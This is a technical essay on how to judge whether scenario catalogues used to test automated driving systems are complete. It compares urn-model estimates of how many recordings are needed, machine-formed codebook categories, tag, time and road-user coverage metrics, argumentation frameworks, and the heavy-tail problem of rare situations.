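With R = 9,841, one singleton requires about 29,500 draws, close to the 29,986 for the 128-category catalogue. With two singletons, S must satisfy $(1-e^{-S/R})^2 = 0.95$, which gives about 36,200 draws, close to the 35,773 for the 253-category catalogue. The same singleton counts also reproduce the values at p_new = 0.0001 to within about 3%. These counts are an inference, because Roßberg and colleagues do not make this calculation and show the category frequencies only as charts. In the 64-category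 catalogue, the rarest category must have had about nine recordings or more, since a rarer one would have raised the requirement above 3,853.

The same reasoning gives a quick test for any dataset. If the rarest category occurs k times, its estimated probability is k/R and the required number at τ = 0.95 is about 3R/k, so the dataset is large enough only if k is at least 3. At τ = 0.99, k must be at least 5. If several categories are equally rare, each must occur more often, because the calculation requires all of them to turn up again. With ten such categories, each needs six recordings at τ = 0.95.

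This condition depends on neither p_new nor the size of the dataset. A developer with a million recordings and one singleton fails it and, by this calculation, needs three million. As with Hauer's 30-category city list, this happens even if the developer only wants to exclude undiscovered categories as common as one scenario in 1,000. For the highD data, 9,841 independent draws would miss a category that common about once in 19,000 attempts, so the larger catalogues fail only because of categories that are already known. Singletons carry information about how much traffic remains unseen, but the urn calculation includes them only as categories to find again.

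Roßberg and colleagues advise always choosing p_new lower than the probability of every known category. If a dataset has a singleton, p_new would then have to be below 1/R, and the shortcut alone would require more than 3R recordings, so no such dataset could pass. A network that moves spare entries onto isolated scenarios is quite likely to produce singletons.

Two extreme catalogues of the same traffic, neither useful for testing, show how widely the requirement can vary. If a developer puts all 9,841 recordings into one category called "driving" and sets p_new at 0.001, the requirement is 2,994 recordings and the dataset passes easily. If every recording is its own category, the requirement is about 120,000.

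The shortcut, which leaves the known categories out, would avoid this problem and give the same verdict for all three catalogues. But p_new means something different when the categories are finer. Suppose one motorway scenario in 1,000 involves a vehicle that swerves around debris. In a coarse catalogue, this is a single category at the threshold of 0.001. A finer catalogue might divide it into ten, according to the vehicle's speed and the traffic beside it, each with a probability of around 0.0001. At p_new = 0.001, the developer would have ruled out missing the coarse category, but could easily be missing several of the finer ones. A rarity threshold is therefore meaningful only together with a description of how finely the developer divided the categories.

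### The trillions of simulations

Roßberg and colleagues call their numbers approximations because they ran 100,000 simulated collections, while their formula for the required number gives trillions. The formula is $1.96^2\sigma^2/e^2$, where σ is the standard deviation of the number of draws and e is the permitted error. The result is probably so large because they took the 1% error that Hauer and colleagues allowed to mean 0.01 of a draw.

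For the 128-category catalogue at p_new = 0.001, the reported σ is 5,552. With an allowed error of 0.01 draws, the formula gives 1.2 trillion simulations. If the average is around 10,000 draws, as it would be with one singleton, a 1% error is 100 draws and the formula gives about 12,000 simulations. The 100,000 simulations were therefore more than enough for a 1% error. Some published values still differ from the exact ones by more than the sampling error expected from 100,000 simulations. For example, the published 29,544 is below the 29,956 that the hypothetical category requires by itself. Differences of this size do not change which catalogues pass.

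Roßberg and colleagues' comparison of their standard deviations with those of Hauer and colleagues is also misleading, because the two teams appear to have measured different things. Hauer and colleagues ran each complete experiment 30 times and reported how much the required number S varied between experiments. Roßberg and colleagues' values are far too large for that, and seem to describe how much the number of draws varies between individual simulated collections. Roßberg and colleagues instead attribute the difference to fewer simulations and rarer categories.

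### Frequencies that are not those of the road

The urn model requires the probability of each category in real traffic, which the CVQ-VAE catalogues do not provide. Roßberg and colleagues balanced the data so that the three manoeuvres were about equally common, so roughly two thirds of their scenarios lead to a lane change. *The highD Dataset* (Krajewski, Bock and colleagues, 2018) reports 5,600 complete lane changes among 110,000 vehicles in the original recordings, or about one for every twenty.

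Balancing is reasonable for training a classifier, which could otherwise get most predictions right by always predicting "keep lane". But it makes the required number of recordings too low for some categories and too high for others. If each vehicle counts as one scenario, lane changes are about 13 times as frequent in the balanced data as on the road, and lane keeping is about a third as frequent. If the singleton in the 128-category catalogue leads to a lane change, its probability on the road is about one in 130,000, and finding it again with 95% probability would take around 390,000 recordings. If the vehicle keeps its lane, it would take about 10,000. These figures are rough, since most vehicles were in view long enough to provide more than one three-second scenario, but they show that 29,986 is not an estimate of how much anyone has to record on a motorway.

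A developer could correct for this by weighting each scenario according to how often its manoeuvre occurs in the original recordings. Roßberg and colleagues do not report doing so.

Roßberg and colleagues also calculate the frequencies from the same training scenarios used to form the categories. The 4,217 test scenarios would have allowed an independent check. If the categories describe traffic in general, most of the 253 should appear again in the test data, though a category seen only once in training would have about a 35% chance of appearing. Roßberg and colleagues do not report how many categories recurred.

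Even with natural frequencies, the catalogue would apply only to a narrow ODD, because Krajewski and colleagues recorded at six places around Cologne, between 8 am and 5 pm, in sunny and windless weather.

### A new kind of scenario has nowhere to go

Step 6 of the procedure by Hauer and colleagues lets a developer stop only if no unknown category has turned up. This condition is useful only if the method can detect an unknown category, and the CVQ-VAE cannot. It assigns every scenario to the nearest entry, however far away that is, so the condition is always met. If the next recording showed a car driving the wrong way, the network would put it into an existing category, and the developer would count it as a familiar scenario.

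The error in the rebuilt paths was about 11 times as high for test scenarios as for training scenarios, for every size of catalogue. The cause could be overfitting, in which the network adapts too closely to its training data. Some of the test scenarios may also have been unlike anything in the catalogue. The assignments can't be used to distinguish between these explanations, because every test scenario received a category whether or not it resembled one.

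Once training ends, a codebook's categories are as fixed as predefined tags. A machine can find unexpected categories in the recordings it trains on, but for later recordings the developer needs a separate novelty detector, a method that recognises when a scenario fits no existing category. This undermines one of the arguments for letting a machine form the categories, the objection by Roßberg and colleagues that predefined tags cannot reveal a scenario that no tag describes.

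Members of the Ingolstadt group had already worked on such detectors. Balasubramanian, Kruber and colleagues pointed out in *Open-set Recognition based on the Combination of Deep Learning and Ensemble Method* (2021) that most scenario classifiers assume every new scenario belongs to a class from the training data. A follow-up by Balasubramanian and others, *Open-World Learning for Traffic Scenarios Categorisation* (2023), describes a complete system for extending a catalogue. One component uses extreme value statistics to recognise scenarios that fit no known category, and a buffer stores them. Another component removes outliers, and a clustering method groups the remaining scenarios into new categories. The system also generates artificial examples of the old categories for training, so that the model does not forget them as it learns the new ones. The system performed better than earlier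 methods in tests on real and simulated data.

A system of this kind would provide the novelty detection that the urn calculation needs. Roßberg and colleagues cite the work but did not include novelty detection in their own pipeline.

The codebook itself provides a simpler signal. In *Uncertainty-Aware Diffusion Model for Multimodal Highway Trajectory Prediction via DDIM Sampling*, Neumeier, Roßberg and colleagues (2026) measure how badly a scenario fits its category using the Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance from the codebook entry scaled by how widely the category's members are spread in each direction. A scenario gets a high value if it lies far from the entry in a direction where the members hardly vary. They use this value to decide how much a prediction of vehicle paths should rely on the category. They do not apply it to completeness, but a developer could have someone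 review the scenarios with high values.

Categories in a fine catalogue can have too few members for the standard calculation of their spread. In 64 dimensions, that calculation needs at least 64 members, but the 253 categories of the 2025 catalogue have 39 on average. Rare categories have the fewest members, and they are the ones for which a developer most needs to know whether a scenario really belongs.

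A detector that misses some scenarios also increases the number of recordings needed. If it recognises a scenario of an unknown kind only half the time, the developer needs about 6/p_new recordings for 95% confidence instead of 3/p_new, because recognised cases arrive at half the rate. More recordings will not reveal a kind of scenario that the detector never recognises. False alarms add work too, since at a rate of 1% somebody has to examine 500 of 50,000 recordings.

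It is unclear how well detectors perform on realistic traffic. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) found that several methods can detect unknown objects or unfamiliar data, but that their relationship to practical scenarios "remains unexplored". *2COOOL* (2025), a workshop paper on unexpected hazards, describes detecting novelty on the road as an area of intense research. According to the project page for *Data-Driven Scenario Analysis for the Validation of Automated Driving Functions*, which Audi funds, the group at Technische Hochschule Ingolstadt intends to assess the uncertainty from previously unobserved scenarios, among other things.

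### What experts still decide

When a network forms the categories, people don't have to define each one. They still have to make other decisions, several of which affect the result of the urn calculation.

| Decision | What Roßberg and colleagues chose | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a scenario | 3 seconds | Whether a slower event fits into one scenario |
| Features | Positions and velocities of up to nine vehicles | Which differences the network can detect; weather and road surface are absent |
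| Behaviour classes | Keep lane, change left, change right | Which scenarios the training pushes apart |
| Distance measure | Straight-line distance between encoded points | Which scenarios count as similar |
| Number of categories | 64, 128 or 256 | How rare the rarest categories are |
| Balance of the data | Equal numbers of each manoeuvre | The estimated occurrence probabilities |
| p_new and τ | 0.001 to 0.00001, and 0.95 | How strong the final claim is |

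On a poster about the same work, Roßberg and colleagues call the behaviour classes a "rule-based pre-grouping", so human-written rules influence even the categories that the machine forms.

Other researchers have made these decisions differently with the same or similar data. Kerber, Wagner and colleagues, in *Clustering of the Scenario Space for the Assessment of Automated Driving*, also used highD, but designed the distance measure by hand. They considered only lane changes and ignored vehicles more than 100 m ahead or 50 m behind. They divided the surroundings of the ego vehicle into eight slots and kept only the nearest vehicle in each. Mütsch, Zipfl and Polley (2025), in *Exploring Semantic Clustering and Similarity Search for Heterogeneous Traffic Scenario Graphs*, represent traffic as a network of related objects and can compare scenarios of different lengths. Each method finds groups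 that look sensible, but the groups may not be the same or lead to the same required number of recordings. Hauer and colleagues had already warned that the number of categories could depend on the distance measure, and that certification authorities might find machine-made categories hard to interpret.

The Ingolstadt group has since moved back towards expert knowledge. Roßberg, Hasirlioglu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Centric Extraction of Scenarios from Highway Traffic Data*, tested whether the network's categories depend on irrelevant details. They took recorded lane-change scenarios and added a car to each, far from the ego vehicle and driving at a constant speed in its own lane. The added car did not affect the ego vehicle's behaviour, so each scenario should have stayed in its category.

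Without expert knowledge, only 6.8% of the altered scenarios stayed in their category. Roßberg and colleagues then trained the network to also predict, from each codebook entry, which of ten changes of behaviour the ego vehicle had made and how strongly each neighbour had influenced it, as measured by a formula adapted from crowd research. With this guidance, 56.8% did. The sample was only 44 scenarios, of which 3 stayed in their category without the guidance and 25 with it, but the difference is too large to be due to chance. The categories also became less mixed, with average entropy falling from 3.01 to 1.24 out of a maximum of 3.32.

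The 2025 network had some guidance from its three behaviour classes, unlike the unguided network in this experiment, so its categories may have been more stable than 6.8% suggests. But even with guidance, more than two fifths of the altered scenarios changed category. If an irrelevant distant car can move a scenario to another category, some rare categories may differ from common ones only in such details. A singleton of that kind would needlessly raise the required number of recordings to about three times the size of the dataset.

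Rules also did better at an earlier stage, finding the moments when a driver's behaviour changes and a new scenario should begin. Roßberg and colleagues marked 119 such moments by hand. A set of rules found 109 of them with 38 false alarms, while a CVQ-VAE found 86 with 199 false alarms. These moments determine how many scenarios a developer gets from the recorded drives and how frequent each category is.

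Roßberg and colleagues conclude that the dataset is not varied enough for reliable grouping from data alone, and that expert knowledge is "indispensable". In 2025 they had presented the reduced need for such knowledge as an advantage. They have not repeated the completeness calculation with the guided categories, so the number of recordings the more stable catalogue would require is still unknown.

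## Starting from a written description of the domain

The highD recordings of German motorways contain no rain, because the drones filmed only in sunny, windless weather. A developer whose ODD includes rain could still run the urn calculation on them and pass, as the 64-category catalogue did. More footage from the same drones in the same weather would not reveal that rain is missing, but anyone who compares the recordings with a written ODD that lists rain will quickly notice.

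The main argument for judging recordings against a written description of the ODD is that a dataset holds no evidence of conditions that never occurred during recording, so that evidence has to come from somewhere else.

A developer can also use the comparison to identify which scenarios to record next. If the dataset lacks cut-ins in the rain, for example, the developer can send vehicles out on wet days, whereas the only remedy for a dataset that fails the urn calculation is to record more. De Gelder and colleagues suggest targeted campaigns of this kind. Such campaigns would distort the frequencies on which the urn model relies, but they don't undermine a coverage percentage, which requires only examples.

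A written description also helps auditors, because a regulator can pick any line and ask for the matching recordings or why there are none. Nobody can ask that about a numbered entry in a neural network's codebook. The description also has a limited number of lines, so a developer can reach 100% coverage of it, whereas the urn calculation always leaves out anything rarer than p_new.

### How tags turn a description into a percentage

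De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, of the Dutch research organisation TNO, ask separately whether the recorded scenarios cover the ODD and whether the catalogue accounts for everything in the recordings. They use tags to answer the first question.

A tag is a label that a scenario carries in addition to its category, such as "rain" or "truck nearby". Every pairing of a category with a tag makes a box, and the developer chooses a number n of scenarios that each box should contain. The tag-based coverage is

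$$\text{Coverage}_{\text{tag}}(n)=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{a}\sum_{j=1}^{b}\min(N_{ij},\,n)}{a\,b\,n}$$

where a is the number of tags, b is the number of categories, and $N_{ij}$ is the number of scenarios in category j that carry tag i. The minimum means that a box counts as full at n, and any further scenarios in it add nothing.

Suppose a developer has two categories and three tags, and wants ten scenarios in each box. These counts are invented:

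| | Truck nearby | Night | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cut-in** | 40 | 10 | 4 |
| **Following a vehicle** | 900 | 120 | 0 |

Four boxes are full and contribute 10 each. Cut-ins in the rain contribute 4, and following in the rain contributes nothing. The total is 44 out of a possible 60, so coverage is 73%. The 900 recordings of following a vehicle near a truck cannot make up for the empty box. To fill every box, the developer needs six more cut-ins and ten cases of following, all in the rain.

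The developer has to choose the categories, the tags and n. For the tags, de Gelder and colleagues point to two international standards, ISO 34503 for describing the ODD and ISO 34504 for the corresponding tags. A published list of tags makes it harder to leave out an inconvenient condition unnoticed, and it lets a regulator compare two developers.

Many conditions vary continuously, so even with the standards, someone has to decide how many millimetres of rain an hour count as heavy. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025) notes that two other guidance documents, ISO/PAS 8800 and *Data Safety*, require well-defined coverage of the operating domain but leave such boundaries to field-specific standards or, where none exist, to expert judgement. A developer who sets the threshold for heavy rain a little lower can cover that category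 with existing recordings.

De Gelder and colleagues applied the formula to highD. They treated each vehicle as the ego vehicle once and assumed it could see everything within 100 m. They ended each recording 100 m before the vehicle's last filmed position, so that cars ahead would not vanish from view. This produced 109,986 small datasets, each with one ego vehicle. The same manoeuvre can appear in several of them, for example as a lane change for the driver who made it and as a cut-in for another driver.

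They used ten categories and 18 tags, which makes 180 boxes. Two of the tags describe the type of a nearby vehicle (car or truck), and eight describe its position around the ego vehicle. One tag applies if it is at least 5 m/s slower than the ego vehicle, and another if it is at least 5 m/s faster. The other six describe what it is doing, such as braking or changing lane to the left.

Every box contained at least ten scenarios, so coverage at n = 10 was 100%. The box with the fewest scenarios, 12, was for cases where the ego vehicle changed lane with another vehicle behind it while a nearby vehicle moved to the right. Calculated from the published counts, coverage is about 97% for n = 100 and 88% for n = 1,000. At n = 1,000, no box in the category of merging into an occupied lane has enough scenarios, because the recordings contain only 819 such merges.

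None of the 18 tags concerns weather, lighting or road layout, so a dataset without rain can score 100%. Adding the tag "rain" creates ten empty boxes and lowers coverage at n = 10 to 180 out of 190, or 95%, which is still a reassuring score for recordings that contain no rain. De Gelder and colleagues mention that one can calculate coverage separately for groups of tags, which helps a good deal. In a weather group with only the tags "dry" and "rain", highD would score 50%. Even so, a list of the empty boxes is more useful to a regulator than any average over all the boxes.

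Some boxes may reasonably stay empty. De Gelder and colleagues note that a cut-in is far less likely on a single-lane road than on a motorway, and they accept that full coverage may be neither possible nor necessary. A developer could cross out such boxes and reach 100% coverage of the rest, but each deletion relies on an assumption about traffic that can be wrong. For example, on a road with one lane in each direction, a driver who overtakes and runs out of space will cut in.

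The formula also treats each tag separately, so a dataset can fill the boxes for "rain" and "night" without containing any recordings of a rainy night.

### Time and road users that no category explains

The tag formula takes the catalogue as given. To check the catalogue itself, de Gelder and colleagues look for parts of the recordings that fit none of its categories.

The time-based metric does this moment by moment. If M(t) is the number of scenarios in progress at time t, and $\mathcal T$ is the set of all recorded moments, then

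$$\text{Coverage}_{\text{time}}(n)=\frac{1}{n\,|\mathcal T|}\sum_{t\in\mathcal T}\min\big(n,\,M(t)\big)$$

With n = 1, this is the share of recorded time when at least one scenario is in progress. A higher n makes sense where several scenarios should overlap, such as when the car ahead brakes while another car overtakes.

In highD, the ten categories accounted for about 75% of the time. In the other 25%, either there were no other road users or none of those present fitted any of the ten descriptions. De Gelder and colleagues found that adding one category, "ego vehicle has no leading vehicle", would raise the figure to 100%. The metric therefore exposed a gap in the catalogue, though a nearly harmless one.

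A catalogue can cover every second and still leave out a relevant vehicle, because a single scenario is enough to cover a moment when ten vehicles are close by. The actor-based metric is therefore the share of relevant road users that play a part in at least one scenario. The developer first defines which road users are relevant, for instance all those that come within 50 m of the ego vehicle.

For highD, de Gelder and colleagues drew an imaginary box around the ego vehicle and varied its size. They counted a vehicle as covered only if it was a main actor, meaning that the scenario could not occur without it. Coverage was 100% only for vehicles in the ego vehicle's own lane and no more than 10 m ahead. It was already lower at 15 m, because in a traffic jam the box also includes the second car ahead, which has no role in any category. Widening the box lowered coverage substantially, because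 the catalogue mostly ignores vehicles in the next lane unless they overtake the ego vehicle or it overtakes them, and it never includes vehicles two lanes away. Extending the box backwards also lowered coverage, because only one category involves a vehicle that can remain behind the ego vehicle throughout.

This result is more informative than the missing 25% of time. A catalogue without a role for the second car ahead can't describe a pile-up that begins there. Whether this matters depends on the ADS, because a system that reacts only to the nearest car would behave the same way whatever the second car did.

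The last of the four metrics combines road users with time. It calculates the share of the relevant time that each relevant road user is part of a scenario, then averages these shares. If a motorcycle spends 20 seconds beside the ego vehicle and is part of a scenario for five of them, it counts as 25% covered, whereas the actor-based metric would count it as fully covered. On highD, the combined metric gave slightly lower results than the actor-based one, except for vehicles ahead in the same lane, where the results were nearly the same.

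### An argument that invites attack

Glasmacher and colleagues treat completeness as a yes-or-no property, so a percentage does not establish it. They propose to argue for it, using measurements as part of the evidence.

The argument is a diagram in goal structuring notation, which engineers use to justify claims about safety. The top claim is that the catalogue is complete. A strategy breaks this into smaller claims, such as that the categories have unambiguous definitions and that they cover the ODD. Further strategies break those down until each claim is small enough to check.

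At each step, Glasmacher and colleagues state a counter-hypothesis, for example that some basic constellation of two road users is missing from the catalogue, and look for evidence that it is true. If they find such evidence, either the strategy was inadequate or the catalogue is incomplete. If the evidence refutes the counter-hypothesis, they treat the step as confirmed. Regulators, simulation engineers, customers or the public can add their own concerns, which go through the same procedure.

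Some of the evidence that a catalogue is complete comes from existing knowledge, including expert surveys. For example, we know without any recordings that radar cannot detect colour, so a catalogue for a system that relies on radar can leave out the colour of cars without being incomplete. Other claims need data, because it is hard to work out in advance all the ways in which road users can move around each other. Someone then has to search recordings for an arrangement of road users that the catalogue lacks, or run simulations to see which details affect the outcome.

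Glasmacher and colleagues applied this to a catalogue for city traffic. They divide a journey into stretches, each an intersection, a roundabout or an ordinary piece of road. Within each stretch, "base scenarios" describe the relation between the ego vehicle and one other road user. These scenarios come from an ontology, a formal list of concepts and the ways they can combine. For example, the concept of following gives one base scenario on a straight road and another during a left turn. Glasmacher and colleagues first argue that no base scenario is missing because they derived all meaningful combinations from the ontology. As they recognise, this still leaves open whether the ontology is complete, so they also turned to real traffic.

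They used inD, a set of drone recordings with 13,499 trajectories of road users at four urban intersections in Germany. Software searched it for every type of base scenario and found 59,253 instances. Every second of the recordings had at least one base scenario, which in de Gelder's terms is a time-based coverage of 100%.

This result carries some weight because Glasmacher and colleagues required each category to be defined by what has to be present. If a catalogue divides road users into vehicles and non-vehicles, everything fits, including things nobody has thought of, so a result of 100% is guaranteed and worthless. By the same rule, the category that completed de Gelder's catalogue, "Ego vehicle has no leading vehicle", looks doubtful. It is defined only by what is absent, so it applies equally to an empty motorway and to one with a pedestrian on it.

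Glasmacher and colleagues also tested whether the catalogue's parameters capture what happened. They described each recorded base scenario by its parameters, rebuilt the paths from the parameters alone and compared them with the originals. The deviations were small. Whether they were small enough depends on how a particular ADS would react to them, which would have to be tested in simulations.

Despite the perfect score, Glasmacher and colleagues call inD "far away from completeness for a reasonable ODD". Its four intersections include no roundabouts or ordinary road, which are two of the three settings in their catalogue. The test therefore supports only the claim that, at this level of detail, the base scenarios describe everything that happened at these four places. Glasmacher and colleagues intended the test as a demonstration of the method.

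Glasmacher and colleagues also assumed a generic ADS that responds only to the movements of other road users, and they excluded perception problems. Their argument therefore does not cover an emergency braking system that misidentifies a road sign as a car. Their definition of completeness also depends on the word "adequately", which they do not explain further, as *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles* (2025) points out.

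The argument also leaves the urn model's questions unanswered. Glasmacher and colleagues found new base scenarios more and more slowly as they went through the data, but they say that judging whether this levelling-off is sufficient depends on occurrence probabilities and a required level of confidence.

### What happens when tags combine

The tag formula does not require a dataset to include a rainy night with a cyclist, which is a different test from a rainy afternoon without one. In *Tree-Based Scenario Classification*, Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues (2023) count combinations instead of single tags.

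In one example, a car approaches a T-junction and three features can vary: whether the car turns left or goes straight on, whether there is oncoming traffic, and whether a pedestrian is crossing. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible classes. One recording of a left turn with oncoming traffic and a pedestrian crossing fills one of them, so coverage is 12.5%.

Many combinations of features cannot occur, such as a lane change on a road with only one lane. Schallau and colleagues therefore arrange the features in a tree, where a feature is available only if the one above it applies. The software adds the numbers of options where features exclude each other and multiplies them where features can combine. Suppose a tree offers either a junction with three optional features or a single-lane road with two. That gives 8 + 4 = 12 classes, and including three types of weather raises the total to 36. Schallau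 and colleagues define each feature with a formula in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. Many formulas allow exceptions. For instance, a vehicle counts as driving through a junction if it is in one for at least 80% of the recorded moments.

Schallau and colleagues ran 100 five-minute drives in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, with up to 200 vehicles and 30 pedestrians. They analysed each drive from the viewpoint of every vehicle, which gave 113,767 segments and 1,104 hours of driving. They then calculated coverage for the full tree and for parts of it.

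| Features included | Possible classes observed |
|---|---|
| Roads, lanes and signs | 100% |
| Weather, time of day and traffic density | 97% |
| Pedestrians crossing, in all environmental conditions | over 90% |
| Behaviour of other road users | 72% |
| Roads and signs together with other road users | 48% |
| Full tree | 26% |

The same drives cover all the combinations or a quarter of them, depending on how many features one combines. The features in the table are all ordinary, but the number of combinations, which doubles with each additional independent yes-or-no feature, grows much faster than the number of recordings.

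Combining features also makes it less useful that every gap has a name. The full tree left 3,702 classes empty, and Schallau and colleagues concede that nobody could usefully analyse so many. They looked instead for pairs of features that never occurred together and found five. One was a yield sign with dense traffic, which was missing because the three simulated towns had only one junction with a yield sign, on a small side road. Another was overtaking with a lane change. Drivers do that every day, so its absence probably has more to do with the simulator's autopilot or the definition of the features than with traffic.

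Class coverage gives an empty class the same weight whether it would occur every hour or once in a century, so a coverage of 26% does not mean that three quarters of traffic is missing. In the tree that combines roads with other road users, 15 of the 175 observed classes contained 75% of all segments. The urn model is better in this respect because it accounts for how often each class occurs.

Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, tries to include the frequencies in the description itself. The paper is about testing systems that recognise objects, and it uses an example to show why complete tests are not enough. Suppose a program recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 pictures of cats and 100 of dogs reports an accuracy of 94%, while one who uses 900 of dogs and 100 of cats reports 86%. Both sets cover both animals, but Germany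 has about three dogs for every four cats, so a user there would experience an accuracy of about 91%.

Wiesbrock therefore adds probabilities to an ontology of the ODD, with automatic train operation as the main example. Giving a probability for every combination of conditions would be impractical, so the developer specifies only how common each condition is and how some depend on others, such as temperature on the season, and an algorithm calculates the rest. The developer can then draw representative test cases from the model and calculate how many are needed for a given level of significance.

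Developers could use such a model to identify which of thousands of empty classes in a scenario catalogue are common enough to worry about. They can calculate similar weighted percentages for the speeds and gaps within a category if they know how those values are distributed. Both calculations need a source for the probabilities, however, and nobody can supply a probability for a condition that is not in the description.

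### Can a fixed list reveal something nobody imagined?

The tag formula is open to the objection from Roßberg and colleagues that predefined tags miss whatever the experts did not imagine. If nobody thought to include a tag for floods, the formula will not count their absence from the dataset as a gap.

De Gelder and colleagues can reply that their other metrics should reveal a new kind of event, because it would leave seconds or road users that fit no category. These are visible even if nobody has a name for them. A catalogue with positive definitions can leave data uncategorized in this way, unlike the network of Roßberg and colleagues, which assigns every scenario to its nearest category.

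There is some evidence that this works. Braat, Buermann and colleagues (2025), in *What Did I Learn?*, searched recordings from the nuPlan dataset for nine patterns, such as driving on a straight road or entering a roundabout, and labelled scenes that matched none of them "unknown". In Boston, 1,618 of 72,480 scenes (about 2%) were unknown, as were 5,457 of 179,144 (about 3%) in Singapore. In one unknown scene they examined, the vehicle appeared to be in a car park. None of the nine patterns describes a car park, and recounting the scenes that matched those patterns would not have revealed the gap.

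Unexplained scenes only help if there are few enough for someone to examine. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (Mühlenstädt and Bause, 2026) represents a traffic scene as a network, with a node for each road user and links for relations such as "follows" or "drives in the opposite direction". Mühlenstädt and Bause defined 18 typical patterns by hand and searched for them in 17,000 real scenes from American cities and 2,050 simulated ones. The patterns accounted for 62% of road users. The other 38% may include something new and dangerous, but most are probably ordinary cars in arrangements that nobody defined, and a reviewer has no quick way to tell them apart.

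Adding categories or broadening the existing ones leaves less of a recording unexplained, but broadening can do this without making the catalogue more complete, as de Gelder and colleagues themselves show. A catalogue with two categories, "driving on motorway" and "driving on a non-motorway road", accounts for 100% of the time in any recording, even one made during a flood or an earthquake.

More realistic categories have the same weakness. Suppose the car ahead is travelling at a steady speed while a ladder comes loose on its roof. In de Gelder's catalogue, every second of this belongs to "leading vehicle cruising". The car is a main actor in that scenario, so the actor-based metric also counts it as covered. Every coverage metric can be 100% even though the categories do not record the danger, which is the loose ladder. A new kind of event leaves time uncovered only if it also breaks one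 of the existing definitions.

The actor-based metric is harder to satisfy with broad categories, as long as each category specifies exactly which road users belong to it. If the catalogue contained "ego vehicle has no leading vehicle", the time-based metric would miss a car driving the wrong way in the next lane. The actor-based metric would still count that car as a road user without a role. But this works only if the sensors and software recorded the object as a road user, which is far from certain for a loose ladder, a deer or a patch of oil.

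Narrow categories are more sensitive to novelty, but they fill slowly, and with 18 tags, each new category adds 18 boxes to fill. De Gelder and colleagues therefore note a trade-off between a high score on the recordings and a high score on the ODD. They leave the question of which values would be good enough to future research.

Mistakes by the software can also make coverage look better than it is. If a program wrongly reports a certain rare event in one scene out of 10,000, then 100,000 scenes yield about ten false examples. These fill a box that requires ten, possibly without a single real case. The rarer the event, the larger the share of false examples, so the problem is worst in the boxes that a developer most wants to check. Someone should watch the recordings for at least those boxes. De Gelder and colleagues list false detections among the limits of their metrics, along with missed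 detections, which make coverage look worse than it is.

Machine labelling makes this more pressing. In *SCOUT*, Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues (2025) labelled 90,000 scenes from a fleet of automated vehicles with 68 types of conflict between road users, taken from a large American study of human drivers. A mostly automated tool designed by experts labelled 10,000 scenes, and Yildiz and colleagues used some of these to train a model that processes images and text. That model labelled the other 80,000. They then trained a much smaller model on those 80,000 scenes to reproduce the labels from data that the vehicle's own software already produces. The small model takes about 7 seconds per scene, compared with 10 to 15 minutes for a person. Averaged over the groups of conflicts, 82% of its positive labels were correct, and it found 79% of the actual cases.

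This removes much of the work of measuring coverage, but the list of 68 conflict types remains fixed. The model outputs yes or no for each type, so a conflict of an unknown type would ideally get 68 noes. In ordinary driving, a scene in which nothing happened would get the same result. However, Yildiz and colleagues describe a process that first selects scenes in which the sensors registered something unusual, such as hard braking or a small distance to another object. A scene that passes this filter and then gets 68 noes would be a good candidate for human review, though they do not report using the labels in this way.

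Another way around the limits of a list is to compare one dataset with another. Mühlenstädt and Bause found that a pattern at intersections, in which a car leaves the lane and exposes another vehicle ahead, occurred in 8.2% of the real scenes but only 0.3% of the simulated ones. Within a pattern, they also found that the simulation had too few neighbouring vehicles travelling at 12 to 15 m/s. To rely less on patterns defined by hand, they trained a neural network to place similar scenes close together, so that one could look for regions with real scenes but no simulated ones. So far they mostly describe how this comparison would work. It could reveal a kind of event that nobody had named, if at least one of the datasets contains it.

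High coverage is also weak evidence about how well a system drives. Braat and colleagues trained a path-planning network on the Singapore scenes and tested it in Boston. They scored each Boston scene higher if similar scenes were common in the training data and lower if the scene was complex. The planner's errors fell as the score rose, but the correlations were only about −0.1, so the score explained roughly 1% of the variation in the errors.

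The written description and the urn model can make up for some of each other's weaknesses. The urn calculation only works if somebody notices the unknown categories, and a practical way to notice them is to look for time and road users that the description doesn't explain. The calculation gives an idea of how long to keep looking, provided that the unknown kind of event always leaves something unexplained. Neither method helps with the loose ladder, because the recording goes into a familiar category and more recordings don't change that.

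In the TNO report *Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, de Gelder, Op den Camp and colleagues (2024) accept that real operating conditions typically include scenarios that are "simply unknown beforehand". They therefore add in-service monitoring as a final step after approval, partly to find scenarios that the assessment missed.

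## Handling unseen situations after deployment

Philip Koopman, who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, thinks developers will never catch every unusual situation because there are effectively infinitely many. Some involve strange objects, and in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* he recalls stop signs at naval air stations that told drivers to yield to crossing jet fighters.

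Other unseen situations are new combinations of ordinary things. If a pedestrian rests a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign, a car should stop, let the person cross and drive on. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should stop and wait until the worker flips the sign to "slow". Any decent dataset contains pedestrians, poles and stop signs, so someone checking it against a list of tags could mark all three as covered even if no recording shows a construction worker holding a stop sign.

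Koopman asks instead whether developers can catch enough of these situations that people will accept the risk from the rest. He thinks robotaxis are at least a decade away from that point, if they can reach it at all.

### One surprise per million miles, in two versions

Koopman (2018) compared two hypothetical cases in slides for a NASA workshop. In both, a vehicle drives a billion test miles and meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles on average, so it meets about 1,000 surprises.

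| | 100 kinds of surprise | 100,000 kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between encounters with a given kind | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Kinds that appear during the tests | All, about ten times each | About 1% |
| Distance between surprises once engineers have fixed those kinds | No surprises left | 1.01 million miles |

If there are 100 kinds of dangerous situation, a billion miles of testing will probably reveal them all, and the engineers can remove the danger. If there are 100,000 kinds, the engineers fix about 1,000, and the other 99,000 keep causing surprises at a rate only 1% lower than before. Halving the rate would take about 69 billion miles, even if every fix worked.

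Koopman calls this a heavy tail, meaning that each kind of event is rare, but there are so many kinds that together they matter. In a 2018 blog post, *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, he warned that with a heavy tail, the simple approach of driving until something fails and then fixing it might not work.

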